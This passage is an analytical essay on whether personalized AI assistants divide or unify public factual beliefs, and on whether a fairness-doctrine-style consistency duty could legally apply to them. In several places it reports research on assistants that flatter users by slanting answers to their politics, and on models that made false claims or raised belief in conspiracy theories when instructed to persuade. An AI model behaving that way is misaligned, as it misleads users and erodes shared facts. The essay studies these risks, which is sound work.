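Tailored political messages are closer to what an assistant might produce. In another experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues removed political ads from some users' Facebook and Instagram feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 election. Campaigns had aimed most presidential ads at their own supporters, so this removed a form of personalized political messaging. It had no detectable effect on knowledge or polarization. This is weak evidence about assistants' answers, though, because people don't ask to see ads and know that campaigns paid for them.

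The newest large study, *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Li, Bond and colleagues, 2026), also finds little effect of social media on factual beliefs. It followed two panels of Americans through their devices, one during the 2020 campaign and one during the pandemic. People who spent more time on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram were, on average, no worse at telling true claims from false ones. But the study measured time on a platform, not what people saw there, and two heavy users with equal scores could have got different claims right. Average accuracy could therefore hold steady while people agreed on fewer facts.

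### From different beliefs to hostility or deadlock

People can also agree on a fact and draw opposite conclusions from it. For *Same Facts, Different Interpretations* (2007), Gaines, Kuklinski and colleagues surveyed the same people repeatedly during the Iraq war. As American deaths rose, Democrats and Republicans both raised their estimates of the death toll, but Democrats tended to call the losses large and Republicans moderate or small. When the army found no weapons of mass destruction, many Republicans accepted this but reasoned that Iraq had moved or destroyed them. Opinions about the war followed these interpretations more closely than they followed the facts.

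Corrections have the same limit. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020), Nyhan, Porter and colleagues tested a fact-check of Donald Trump's claim, in a 2016 convention speech, that crime was rising. Readers' beliefs about crime became more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but their feelings about Trump barely changed. We therefore shouldn't expect a shared baseline to produce agreement about candidates.

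Surveys may exaggerate how far apart the factual beliefs of different parties' supporters are. Some respondents give the answer that flatters their party even when they know better or have no idea, which researchers call partisan cheerleading. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), offered small payments for correct answers, and the gap between the parties shrank by more than half. When they also paid people for admitting that they didn't know, it shrank by about 80%. Prior, Sood and Khanna found in *You Cannot Be Serious* (2015) that payments also narrowed the gap in answers about the economy.

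These results are good news for the shared baseline, but if many people say "don't know" once they gain nothing by bluffing, they hold no firm belief on the question. An assistant might supply their first one, which should be easier than changing a belief they already hold. Cheerleading also complicates the CNN experiment, because some of the Fox viewers who changed their answers may have become less eager to defend their side rather than better informed.

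The Facebook deactivation experiment only partly tests whether information affects hostility, because it took information away without giving each party a different set of facts. It also lasted only a few weeks. Allcott and colleagues found effects close to zero on both affective and issue polarization, although leaving Facebook seems to have changed what people knew about the news.

Divided news is also unlikely to be the main cause of deadlock in Congress. By Martin and Yurukoglu's index, polarization grew more than ten times as fast in the House of Representatives as among the public between 1996 and 2014. The public's index would have to rise by nearly 60% to match that of a typical House, but cable news raised it by 2.5% in their simulation.

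Losing common ground can do harm even without hostility. Voters can't punish misconduct or reward achievements they never hear about. Broockman and Kalla consider this the main danger of partisan filtering. They found that a month of watching CNN lowered participants' ratings of Trump by 3 points, but saw no effect on how they voted in 2020. This is weak evidence that votes were unaffected, because the sample was small. If about 90% of each group voted for Trump, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 4 points before any adjustment for earlier voting, and many elections are decided by less than that.

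### What changes in a one-to-one conversation

The finding that users' choices matter more than algorithms may not hold for assistants. Google offers a page of links and the user picks one, so Robertson and colleagues could compare what people saw with what they chose. An assistant writes a single answer from its sources. The user still chooses the question, but the model makes most of the later choices about which facts to include. The same outlet's reporting can also change as it moves between media, and Kim and Carlson (2026) suggest that such changes partly explain why studies of different platforms conflict. An assistant changes the content more than most platforms do, since it rewrites everything.

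People also read an assistant's answers differently from social media posts. A political post on Facebook competes with a dozen posts about other things, whereas someone who asks an assistant about tariffs wants an answer and will probably read it. They can also question the answer, and experiments have shown that conversations with chatbots can change beliefs. Each answer may therefore have more influence than a post, but most people rarely ask assistants about politics, so their total exposure stays small.

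Regular Fox viewers knew that CNN was the other side's channel. After a month of watching it, they could compare the two, and they were more likely to doubt that Fox would report Trump's misdeeds, by 0.20 standard deviations. When a Republican and a Democrat use the same AI assistant, the answers have no partisan label, and neither user sees the other's answers to compare.

An assistant that slants its answers toward each user's views has less room to persuade, because the slant mostly reaches people who already agree with it. In Martin and Yurukoglu's model for 2008, watching three more minutes of Fox News a week raised the chance of voting Republican by 1.03 percentage points for a typical Democrat but only 0.45 for a typical Republican. Over a longer period, the same model gives more cause for concern. Cable news polarized its simulated viewers only if they preferred like-minded channels,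 but personalization could give people like-minded answers whether or not they prefer them.

For now, the slant that researchers have measured in ordinary accounts is probably too small to change beliefs much. Swapping hours of Fox for hours of CNN every week moved beliefs by 6 or 7 points. The Princeton audit implies that the average answers to Democrats and Republicans differ in slant by about 0.20 standard deviations, likely far less than the two networks differ. If that difference moved users' beliefs by 0.02 standard deviations, an experiment would need about 39,000 people in each of two equal groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect (about 15.7/d² per group for an effect of size d). Finding no effect in a study of ordinary size would therefore be weak evidence that there is none.

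Even a large study would miss part of the problem if it randomized individuals. When Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook, the participants' friends stayed on it and could still pass on the news. The researchers warn that removing everyone could have different effects. Similarly, a user who gets a partial answer from an assistant today may hear the rest from a colleague who read it elsewhere. If most people relied on assistants that left out whatever their own side tended to overlook, fewer colleagues would have the missing information to pass on.

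## Could assistants bring public beliefs closer together?

Assistants might also bring public beliefs closer together by giving people who now rely on rival news sources roughly the same facts. A few companies supply most of the answers, their models learn from much the same text, and experiments show that a conversation with a model can change what someone believes. However, most of those experiments used models instructed to persuade. The evidence that everyday use would bring the public's beliefs together comes mainly from a simulation.

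### The case for convergence

Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, argues that people who ask a chatbot instead of scrolling a social media feed should get better information and less of the political fringe. Kotran reasons that feeds, where many people had come to get their information, reward engagement rather than accuracy, while chatbot makers' most important customers are businesses such as law firms and banks, which have little use for a product that gets facts wrong. Kotran also notes that chatbots have become a normal way to look things up, and that a quarter of American adults use one every day.

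Whether assistants bring beliefs closer together depends largely on what they replace. Someone who asks a chatbot about tariffs might otherwise have searched Google. Replacing that search adds little common ground, because strong Republicans and strong Democrats already got almost the same news results from Google.

Kotran credits earlier writers with the idea. The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, divides media into converging ones, which bring people's pictures of the world closer together, and diverging ones, which pull them apart. The printing press was diverging because it let readers compare texts that contradicted each other, while American network television was converging. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time showed one of three newscasts, and the three competitors had little reason to differ. Matthews considers chatbots converging too, because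 companies train them on very similar text.

Matthews's main example is the death of Renee Good, whom an immigration agent shot in Minneapolis while she was driving. Users of X asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, whether the video showed Good trying to run the agent over. Grok said it didn't, which annoyed many conservatives in the thread. Matthews says that Claude, GPT and Gemini give similar answers. This is only one case, though, and it's easier to agree about a video than about the effects of a tariff.

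Matthews also assumes that chatbots behave much the same for everyone until users give them context, and that few people give them much. Memory weakens this assumption because it now supplies context automatically. However, the Princeton audit suggests that the effect on political answers is still small.

In his March 2026 essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, the philosopher Dan Williams argues that social media moved influence from experts to the public and that language models are moving it back. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes Williams's commercial reasons. A company that hopes to sell expert-level intelligence gains little from partisan or false answers, which could damage its reputation or get it sued. The news site Hvylya reports two further reasons. A chatbot can take each sceptic through the evidence and address their particular doubts.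 It also does this politely, without the audience that makes people perform on social media. Williams calls the thesis "highly speculative" and admits that it rests mostly on personal use of the models.

Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, think commercial incentives work against bringing beliefs closer together. OpenAI was showing adverts in ChatGPT by February 2026, and within six weeks they were earning money at an annualised rate of more than $100 million. A company that relies on adverts wants people to stay longer, and people tend to stay with a chatbot that agrees with them. Brady and Finkel expect this to reward flattery even if no advertiser influences an answer.

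But advertising also paid for the three networks' newscasts, Matthews's best example of convergence. The networks had to show everyone the same programme, so they sold more adverts by offending as few viewers as possible. A chatbot can give each user a different answer, so the same need for attention could push users' beliefs further apart.

### The Financial Times simulation

John Burn-Murdoch tried to estimate the overall effect in a Financial Times article, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (March 28, 2026). According to Hvylya, he took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of Americans' political views, and had simulated users discuss each one several times with Grok, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. Half the users had personas based on real Americans' beliefs, and half had no political background. He matched users to chatbots using YouGov data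 on which assistants each party's supporters prefer.

Grok moved users toward the centre-right, while the other three chatbots moved them toward the centre-left, all by similar amounts. Hardliners on both sides became less extreme on average, even when the chatbot had information about their politics.

James Rosen-Birch, in a critique for UnHerd (2026), explains how the simulation updated each user's opinion:

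*new opinion = 0.8 × user's first opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's response*

Much of the result follows from this formula. On an opinion scale from −3 to +3, if a chatbot answers everyone at 0, users who start at −3 and +3 finish at −2.4 and +2.4. If it meets them halfway, at −1.5 and +1.5, they finish at −2.7 and +2.7. They stay where they were if it agrees with them completely, and they move apart only if it is more extreme than they are. So the simulation found that the chatbots were more moderate than hardline users, but how far that would move a real person is an assumption.

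The 20% weight is hard to defend. Rosen-Birch points out that Burn-Murdoch took it from a study in *Science* of models instructed to persuade people, which assistants don't normally do when answering questions. Rosen-Birch also complains that the analysis ignores sycophancy. That seems unfair, since Burn-Murdoch found the same pattern when the chatbots knew users' leanings. However, simulated users may draw out less flattery than real ones.

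Burn-Murdoch's results also concern political opinions more than knowledge. Two people can move toward the centre on immigration without agreeing on any statistics about it.

### What happens when real people talk to a model

Experiments with real people give firmer evidence. For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, responding to the evidence each person had offered. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. By contrast, the Fox viewers who were paid to watch CNN had returned to their old opinions after two months, though they had also gone back to watching Fox.

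Conversations with AI models can change political attitudes too. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), 2,306 Americans talked to a model that argued for one of the two main candidates before the 2024 election. The model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and the one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. The models relied mostly on facts and evidence, but some of their claims were false, and in all three countries the models arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims.

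The *Science* study that Burn-Murdoch drew on, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), is much larger. It tested 19 models with 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Between 36% and 42% of the immediate persuasive effect remained a month later. Models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Giving a model information about the user added less than one percentage point to its effect. So knowing someone's politics doesn't make a model's argument much more persuasive, but an assistant could still use that knowledge to choose which side to argue.

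Whether persuasive assistants bring people's beliefs closer together depends on how they select evidence. Suppose a Democrat and a Republican are wrong about the crime rate in opposite directions. If their assistants argue from the same evidence, both users move toward the correct figure. If each assistant looks for evidence that its user is right, each user hears a good argument for a false belief. Brady and Finkel point out that the encouraging results come from chatbots that researchers designed to challenge people, and that a company that wanted to keep its users would be unlikely to design one that way.

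In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), about 2,700 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue either for or against it. A version without the usual safeguards was about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it, and the standard version produced similar results. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories.

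This last result supports the convergence hypothesis because it suggests that accurate assistants would tend to move people's beliefs in the same direction. It is less reassuring about ordinary politics. Most conspiracy theories have little true evidence behind them, but an argument about tariffs has plenty on both sides, and an assistant could mislead users on either side by choosing which evidence to show them.

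### Too much sameness

Convergence also has drawbacks. The networks' shared picture of the world left a lot out and was hard to challenge. Matthews recalls that in 1961 the head of CBS fired Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, activists who defied segregation on buses in the South. Hvylya reports that Williams has a similar worry about language models, because expert opinion is often wrong and society might lose a useful variety of views. If most people rely on a few models, they may also all pick up the same error.

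An answer that is the same for every user can be politically slanted too. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes an analysis that found popular chatbots tend to favour certain parties when users ask whom to vote for. If a chatbot favoured the same parties for everyone, it would bring voters' views closer together by moving them all towards those parties.

In September, ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* (2026) reported that even the most varied of 27 systems was nearly 19% less varied than a web search. It was based on *What and Whose Knowledge?* by Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), who asked each system about 155 topics in 200 wordings, such as a request for an essay on democracy. They used a language model to split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and grouped claims with the same meaning.

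The researchers measured variety with Hill-Shannon diversity, a formula ecologists use for species. If pᵢ is the share of all claims that have meaning i, the score is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). Four claims that appear equally often give a score of 4. If one of them makes up 70% and the others 10% each, the score drops to about 2.6, because most of what people read is the same claim.

GPT-5, the most varied system, averaged 2,621, and a sample of up to 40 Google results per topic averaged 3,110. Search was 18.7% more varied than GPT-5, which means GPT-5 was 15.7% less varied than search, rather than 19%. The true gap is probably wider, because the researchers' sample of search results captured less of the available variety.

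Variety has been increasing in most model families, with some of the largest gains in GPT-5. Models gave more varied answers when they drew on web pages than when they relied on training alone. Larger models were less varied than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorize more. The lack of variety also affects some countries more than others. On topics from five of eight countries outside the United States, the models' claims matched English Wikipedia significantly better than Wikipedia in the local language.

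It isn't clear what score would be best for a shared baseline. Wright and colleagues pool the claims from all 200 wordings, so a system can score higher because each answer includes more facts or because different wordings bring out different facts. Fuller answers would help common ground, but answers that depend on the wording would weaken it. The comparison with search also concerns what people could find collectively, rather than what each person reads. Hardly anyone reads 40 web pages about the Berlin Wall, and one good answer may contain more separate claims than the two or three pages a person opens.

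### What if each party has its own assistant?

Two assistants could each be consistent and still divide the public if Republicans used one and Democrats the other. There are some signs of this on X. According to The Argument's *Are you there Grok?*, users there ask Grok thousands of times a day whether a post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *@Grok is this true?*, compared such requests with similar ones to the AI search company Perplexity's bot. People who asked Grok were more likely to be Republicans than people who asked Perplexity's bot. When both bots rated the same post, they agreed only slightly more than half the time. In about one in seven cases, one bot rated the claim true and the other false.

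These rates of disagreement are high, but people mostly ask for checks on claims that are already in dispute, so the bots should agree more often on everyday questions. In a survey experiment by the same researchers, the bots' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate. However, when participants knew a check came from Grok, their response depended on their party. A product's political reputation can therefore limit how much common ground it creates, even when its answer is right.

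The choice of assistant can affect an answer as much as who the user is. When Bisbee and colleagues' audit asked about illegal voting, ChatGPT's and Grok's answers to liberal personas differed about as much as Grok's answers to liberal and extreme conservative personas. Models can differ far more when a question calls for judgement. Researchers at the University of Salford asked six models to vote as each of 42,265 simulated residents in a British by-election. The models had identical information, but the share of votes they gave to the party Reform UK ranged from 38.5% to 80.5%. The models were making predictions rather than stating facts, but users also ask assistants to predict what a policy will do.

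Burn-Murdoch's formula shows how separate assistants could push moderates apart even while hardliners move toward the center, as they did in the simulation. Suppose Republicans use an assistant that always answers at +0.5, and Democrats use one that always answers at −0.5. A hardline Republican at +3 moves to +2.5, and a hardline Democrat at −3 moves to −2.5. But a moderate Republican at +0.2 moves to +0.26, and a moderate Democrat at −0.2 moves to −0.26. This fits the finding that Grok nudged most users to the right while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged most users to the left.

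The size of the biggest products limits this sorting for now. Kotran reports that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users and Gemini more than a billion monthly users, and products that large almost certainly serve many supporters of both parties. New competitors could change that. A commenter on Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) noted that American radio served niche audiences better than television did, partly because programmes cost less to make. Partisan assistants could also be cheap to make, because a company can give an existing model partisan instructions for very little money instead of paying to train a leading model.

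A duty on each provider to keep its answers consistent would not touch this problem. Differences in what people hear have two parts:

*total variation = average variation within each assistant + variation between the assistants' averages*

The duty would make each assistant's answers vary less from user to user, but it would not reduce the differences between assistants. A Republican who asked Grok and a Democrat who asked ChatGPT could get contradictory answers even if both companies fully complied. To catch this, a regulator would have to compare the companies' answers and, where they conflicted, decide which was right or require both to report the dispute. The duty might even encourage people who want congenial answers to choose an assistant for its politics, because no assistant would adjust its facts to suit them.

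## What did the fairness doctrine require, and could it apply to assistants?

From 1949 to 1987, the fairness doctrine required US radio and television stations to cover controversial public issues and to air contrasting views on them. Congress probably couldn't impose the same duty on AI assistants, because the Supreme Court accepted it only for broadcasters, who use scarce public airwaves. The doctrine was also meant to bring several views into broadcasts that anyone could hear, which is a different problem from keeping the facts the same across different users' private conversations.

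### From a ban on advocacy to two duties

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, first tried to keep station owners' opinions off the air. In the late 1930s a Boston radio station broadcast political editorials, and a rival company, Mayflower Broadcasting, applied for the station's licence. In its 1941 Mayflower decision, the FCC let the station keep the licence after the station promised to air no more editorials. The FCC added that "the broadcaster cannot be an advocate", which stations took as a general ban on editorials.

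Eight years later, the FCC reversed its position in *Editorializing by Broadcast Licensees* (1949), which allowed owners to state their opinions if their stations gave the public a reasonable chance to hear opposing ones. Stations now had to spend a reasonable share of their airtime on public issues and present contrasting views on them. If no opponent came forward or paid for time, the station had to find a speaker and cover the cost.

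Under the fairness doctrine, stations chose the issues, the speakers and the format, and were never required to provide equal time. A separate law, still in force, gives rival candidates equal opportunities to appear.

The FCC's 1949 report also said that no discussion could be fair in "a climate of false or misleading information", and that station owners who suppressed or slanted the basic facts of a controversy would be abusing their position. This is the closest the doctrine came to protecting a shared base of facts. But when the FCC summarized the doctrine in 1985, it listed only the two duties on coverage and contrasting views.

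In 1967 the FCC added a more precise rule on personal attacks. If someone attacked the honesty or character of an identified person or group during a discussion of a controversial issue, the station had a week to notify the target, send a script, tape or summary of the attack, and offer time to reply. News programmes and attacks by one candidate on another were exempt. A similar rule gave candidates a chance to answer editorials that opposed them or endorsed their rivals.

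### How complaints worked and who used them

A listener who thought a station was one-sided had to complain first to the station, then to the FCC, with enough evidence to suggest a violation. The D.C. Circuit (1979), a federal appeals court, noted that the FCC received about 2,400 complaints in fiscal year 1973 and required the broadcaster to respond in only 94 cases, or 4%. After the station responded, the FCC considered whether it had acted reasonably. If it hadn't, the FCC usually ordered it to air more programming on the neglected side.

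The harshest penalty was the loss of the station's licence, which came up for renewal every few years. In 1970 the FCC refused to renew the licence of WXUR, a station near Philadelphia, partly for fairness violations, although an FCC hearing examiner had recommended renewal because the station aired so much debate. The appeals court upheld the refusal on other grounds in *Brandywine-Main Line Radio Inc v. Federal Communications Commission* (1972). The doctrine's defenders could point to WLBT, a Mississippi television station that censored network coverage of the civil rights movement and lost its licence after a federal appeals court intervened in 1969.

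Even a complaint that failed could be expensive. The FCC's *Fairness Report* (1985) describes one against KREM-TV in Spokane, Washington, over its coverage of a bond issue for a world's fair. The FCC took 20 months to clear the station, which by then had spent at least $20,000 on lawyers and 481 hours of managers' and journalists' time. The city's three television stations together made about $494,000 in profit in 1972, so the legal bill alone was about 12% of an average station's annual profit.

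Politicians exploited these costs. Bill Ruder, an official in the Kennedy administration, later acknowledged that the strategy was to use the doctrine to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until they found it too expensive to continue. A memo to the Democratic National Committee explained that small stations carried right-wing programmes because the producers paid cash, and would start dropping them if they also had to give away time for replies.

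Local officials and federal agencies complained too. In 1981 the mayor of Milwaukee filed a complaint about a station's critical editorials. The mayor lost, but the case lasted three years and cost the station more than $17,000 in legal fees. After the Central Intelligence Agency complained about ABC, the FCC left government agencies free to file more complaints, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Chilling Effect' Cited in FCC Decision* (1985). Any consistency rule for assistants that relied on complaints would give officials a similar opportunity.

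### Why the Supreme Court accepted the doctrine

The main constitutional case began in November 1964, when the Pennsylvania radio station WGCB broadcast a 15-minute programme in which the preacher Billy James Hargis talked about Fred Cook, who had written a book attacking the Republican politician Barry Goldwater. Hargis said that a newspaper had fired Cook for making false charges and that Cook had then worked for a Communist-affiliated publication. Cook asked for free time to reply. The station refused, and the FCC ordered it to provide the time.

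The U.S. Supreme Court's *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969) upheld the order and the personal attack rule without dissent. The Court reasoned that the government has to license some applicants and reject others because two stations on the same frequency drown each other out. Under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and the press, licensees have no better claim to a frequency than the rejected applicants. The government may therefore require a licensee to share the frequency or to act as a trustee for the rejected applicants. The Court concluded that the right of viewers and listeners, rather than that of broadcasters, was "paramount".

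The broadcasters argued that the rules would lead stations to avoid controversial issues. The Court called this danger "at best speculative" but said it would reconsider if experience showed that the doctrine reduced the volume and quality of coverage overall. The broadcasters also argued that frequencies were no longer scarce. The Court disagreed, and added that established stations owed much of their advantage over newcomers to the government's original choice of licensees.

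In a footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court left open whether economic scarcity, meaning a market that can support only a few stations, could justify the doctrine by itself. It also left open whether Congress could require more voices even without scarcity of any kind. Both questions matter for assistants because assistants don't use a scarce frequency.

### The repeal

By 1985 the FCC wanted to end the doctrine. It found that 64% of homes with a television could receive nine or more broadcast channels, up from 21% in 1972, and that the number of radio stations had grown by 30% since 1974. But it kept the doctrine because Congress may have written it into law in 1959. In 1986 the D.C. Circuit ruled that no statute required the doctrine.

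The final case began in 1982, when the television station WTVH in Syracuse, New York, ran adverts that called a nuclear power plant a "sound investment". The Syracuse Peace Council, a local activist group, complained that the station hadn't aired the other side. The FCC at first agreed, but reconsidered when the station challenged the doctrine itself. In August 1987 it declared the doctrine unconstitutional and contrary to the public interest. Congress had tried to save the doctrine that summer by writing it into law, but President Reagan vetoed the bill.

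The D.C. Circuit's *Syracuse Peace Council v. Federal Communications Commission* (1989) upheld the repeal as a reasonable policy choice and declined to rule on the constitutional question. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in 1990, so *Red Lion* remained precedent. The personal attack and editorial rules stayed in effect until 2000. The *Joint Statement of Commissioners Powell and Furchtgott-Roth* (1998) complained that the FCC had kept them only through "administrative deadlock", more than a decade after their legal basis had disappeared.

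### Did the doctrine discourage coverage?

The FCC's main argument for repeal was that the doctrine had a chilling effect, discouraging the debate it was supposed to promote. A station could meet its first duty with a small amount of controversial programming. Anything beyond that brought little legal benefit and increased the risk of complaints. The FCC also seldom enforced the first duty. A legal scholar it quoted found only one case up to 1979 in which the agency had ruled against a station for neglecting an issue.

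The FCC cited more than 60 reported examples of a chilling effect, 45 of them supplied by the National Association of Broadcasters, which wanted the doctrine abolished. In one, the manager of two Colorado stations said the doctrine made them "think twice" about controversial issues. Critics objected that many of the examples showed only that broadcasters disliked the doctrine, or that they had received a complaint and carried on as before. When broadcasters later fought the surviving personal attack and editorial rules, an FCC statement defending those rules dismissed their evidence of a chilling effect as "a biased survey".

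Better evidence than a manager's opinion came from one of the doctrine's supporters, the Public Media Center, which helped activists get airtime. It described a campaign that warned stations it would demand free replies if they sold adverts on a particular controversy. More than two thirds of the stations refused to sell any. These stations avoided the issue in their advertising, but they may have gone on covering it in their news.

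The D.C. Circuit accepted that the doctrine deterred some speech, but was "frankly uncertain how anyone could be sure" whether it reduced coverage overall. Every station had operated under the doctrine since 1949, so there was nothing to compare them with.

The FCC lifted some of its rules on radio content in 1981 and the fairness doctrine in 1987. In a paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the economists Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa compared radio programming before and after these changes. They found that informational programming increased dramatically as soon as the rules ended, and concluded that the rules had chilled speech.

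The timing supports them, but radio was also changing in other ways. FM stations had multiplied, and music audiences were leaving AM for FM's better sound. AM stations needed something else to broadcast, and talk was an obvious choice. In 1988 Rush Limbaugh's conservative talk show also went national, and stations could air it in exchange for four minutes of advertising time an hour instead of money. It's hard to separate these causes because no group of stations kept the doctrine for comparison. A count of talk stations also can't show whether their listeners heard more points of view. The doctrine probably made some stations avoid controversy, but its effect on the overall quality of coverage is still unknown.

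### Did the repeal polarize Americans?

People who want the doctrine back often cite the same growth in talk radio as evidence of harm. They argue that the repeal let stations broadcast Limbaugh and similar hosts all day without airing a reply, and that this helped polarize the country. The first claim is plausible. Under the doctrine, a station could have carried Limbaugh, but it would have had to air contrasting views elsewhere in its schedule, and some small stations wouldn't have thought the show worth the trouble.

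The evidence for the second part is much weaker. The doctrine covered broadcast licence holders, and Fox News and MSNBC are cable channels, so it probably wouldn't have restrained them. Even cable news polarized the public only slightly in Martin and Yurukoglu's simulation. The two parties in Congress had also started to move apart well before 1987. Because the repeal took effect everywhere at once, researchers can't compare places with and without the doctrine.

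### Public broadcasts and private answers

An assistant could meet a fairness duty by giving every user contrasting views and still give them different facts, just as consistent answers can all be slanted the same way. For example, it could give every user arguments for and against a tariff, but tell some only about customs revenue and others only about consumer prices.

The doctrine also applied to a station's programming as a whole, so a reply on Thursday could balance an attack on Monday. This made contrasting views available to the public but didn't ensure that any particular listener heard them. An assistant would have to keep the facts consistent in each user's answer, because a user who is missing facts won't come across them in someone else's conversation.

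Outsiders could check a broadcast because everyone received the same one. In the 1970s the American Security Council Education Foundation, a group that favoured a stronger defence, transcribed a year of CBS's evening news and sorted sentences about national security by viewpoint. It classed about 62% as suggesting that the threat was less serious than the government believed or that the country should do less about it. The FCC rejected the group's complaint because "national security" covered too many separate issues, and the D.C. Circuit agreed in 1979. But the group could collect the evidence by itself. An assistant's user sees only their own answers, and has little reason to complain without others' answers to compare them with.

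The FCC argued in 1949 that it could enforce fairness without judging who was right, and this is one feature of the doctrine that carries over to assistants. If a station let only supporters of a bill speak, the FCC could see the imbalance without having an opinion on the bill. A regulator could likewise see that assistants gave two users different figures without knowing which was correct.

Someone would still have to decide which differences between users' answers mattered. The FCC faced a similar problem. The doctrine covered only significant viewpoints, so officials had to judge which ones qualified. By 1985 the FCC feared that this could lead the government to favour some opinions over others. Deciding which claims belong in an answer's factual core carries the same risk.

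### From newspapers to social media feeds

In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Florida law that imposed a similar duty on newspapers. The law required any newspaper that attacked a candidate to print the candidate's reply free of charge. The Court reasoned that editors might avoid political coverage to escape the duty, and that the choice of what to print belongs to editors rather than the government. The law's defenders had argued that a few companies controlled most newspapers and that new competitors could hardly enter the market. The Court took this concern seriously but still ruled against them.

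The government could require a radio station to carry a reply but couldn't require a newspaper to print one. The Supreme Court has since treated newer media more like newspapers. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), it declined to apply *Red Lion*'s lenient standard to cable television, and in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), it noted that the internet has no scarcity comparable to that of broadcast frequencies.

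*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) applied this line of cases to social media. Florida and Texas had passed laws that limited how large platforms could remove or rank users' posts, partly because legislators thought the companies were biased against conservatives. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered. But the majority explained that a company that selects and ranks posts under its own standards is engaged in expression, much like an editor. The government can't override those choices just to create what it considers a better balance of views.

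The majority left open how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond solely to users' behaviour, without any standards of the company's own. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company still makes an expressive choice when it leaves decisions about content to a language model.

### Is an assistant's answer protected speech?

Legal scholars disagree about whether the fairness doctrine could apply to AI assistants. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment generally protects what AI models write. Companies train their models to favor some answers over others, which resembles an editor's work. Users also have a right to receive information, even if its source has no rights of its own. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), for example, the Supreme Court protected Americans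 who wanted to receive Communist propaganda from abroad, without deciding whether the foreign governments that sent it had any right to free speech.

Peter Salib takes the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that speech needs a speaker with something to communicate, and that a model isn't a person with rights. Its developers don't know what it will write in a given conversation, so he thinks its answers don't express their message either. On this view, the government could regulate the answers much as it regulates other products.

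In an early case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide. A federal trial judge in Florida was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive it. The ruling doesn't bind other courts.

For answers about public affairs, the argument from users' rights seems the strongest, because it applies whether or not anyone is speaking through the model. The argument that companies act as editors depends more on the particular answer. If a company trains its assistant to follow written rules on political topics, the assistant's answers on those topics reflect the company's choices. That's harder to say when memory leads the assistant to leave consumer prices out of its answer to one farmer, since nobody at the company decided to omit them.

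### Could anything replace scarcity?

The scarcity of broadcast frequencies can't justify a fairness duty for AI assistants. Nobody needs a share of the airwaves to offer an assistant, and a new assistant doesn't interfere with the others. The government also didn't give today's companies their position by licensing them and turning away their rivals.

Market concentration is the obvious substitute, since a few companies supply most of the answers. *Red Lion* left this possibility open, but *Tornillo* rejected it for newspapers, and *Turner* held that an imperfect market isn't enough to trigger the broadcast standard. The Court eventually upheld the rules in *Turner*, which made cable companies carry local television stations, but it considered those rules neutral about content, and a cable company controlled the wire into each home. An assistant's users, by contrast, can open a rival's app.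 Concentration is a better argument for competition law, which can act against monopolies without regulating what anyone says.

Listeners' rights are a more natural basis for a consistency rule, because the rule is meant to serve the people who read the answers. But in *Red Lion*, the Court put listeners ahead of speakers only after finding that broadcast frequencies were scarce. In *Tornillo*, readers' interest in hearing both sides wasn't enough to uphold the law. Users could also invoke their own rights against a consistency rule if it stopped them from getting answers they asked for.

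A law requiring assistants to present contrasting views would therefore almost certainly fail in the United States if courts treat the answers as speech. A consistency rule has a somewhat better chance because it wouldn't favour any viewpoint. A company could choose any facts it liked, as long as it didn't change them according to the user's politics. If a court decided that such changes merely follow users' behaviour, the question that *Moody* left open might help the rule survive.

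Even so, a regulator would have to read the answers to enforce the rule, and courts are usually hostile to laws that depend on what someone says. The government presumably couldn't order a newspaper to print the same facts in its city and rural editions, and a company could argue that its assistant deserves the same freedom. A requirement to disclose how memory affects answers would raise separate and probably easier questions. Countries without a First Amendment have more room to regulate content, and Britain still requires due impartiality from its broadcasters.

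## What can be learned from the duties of public broadcasters?

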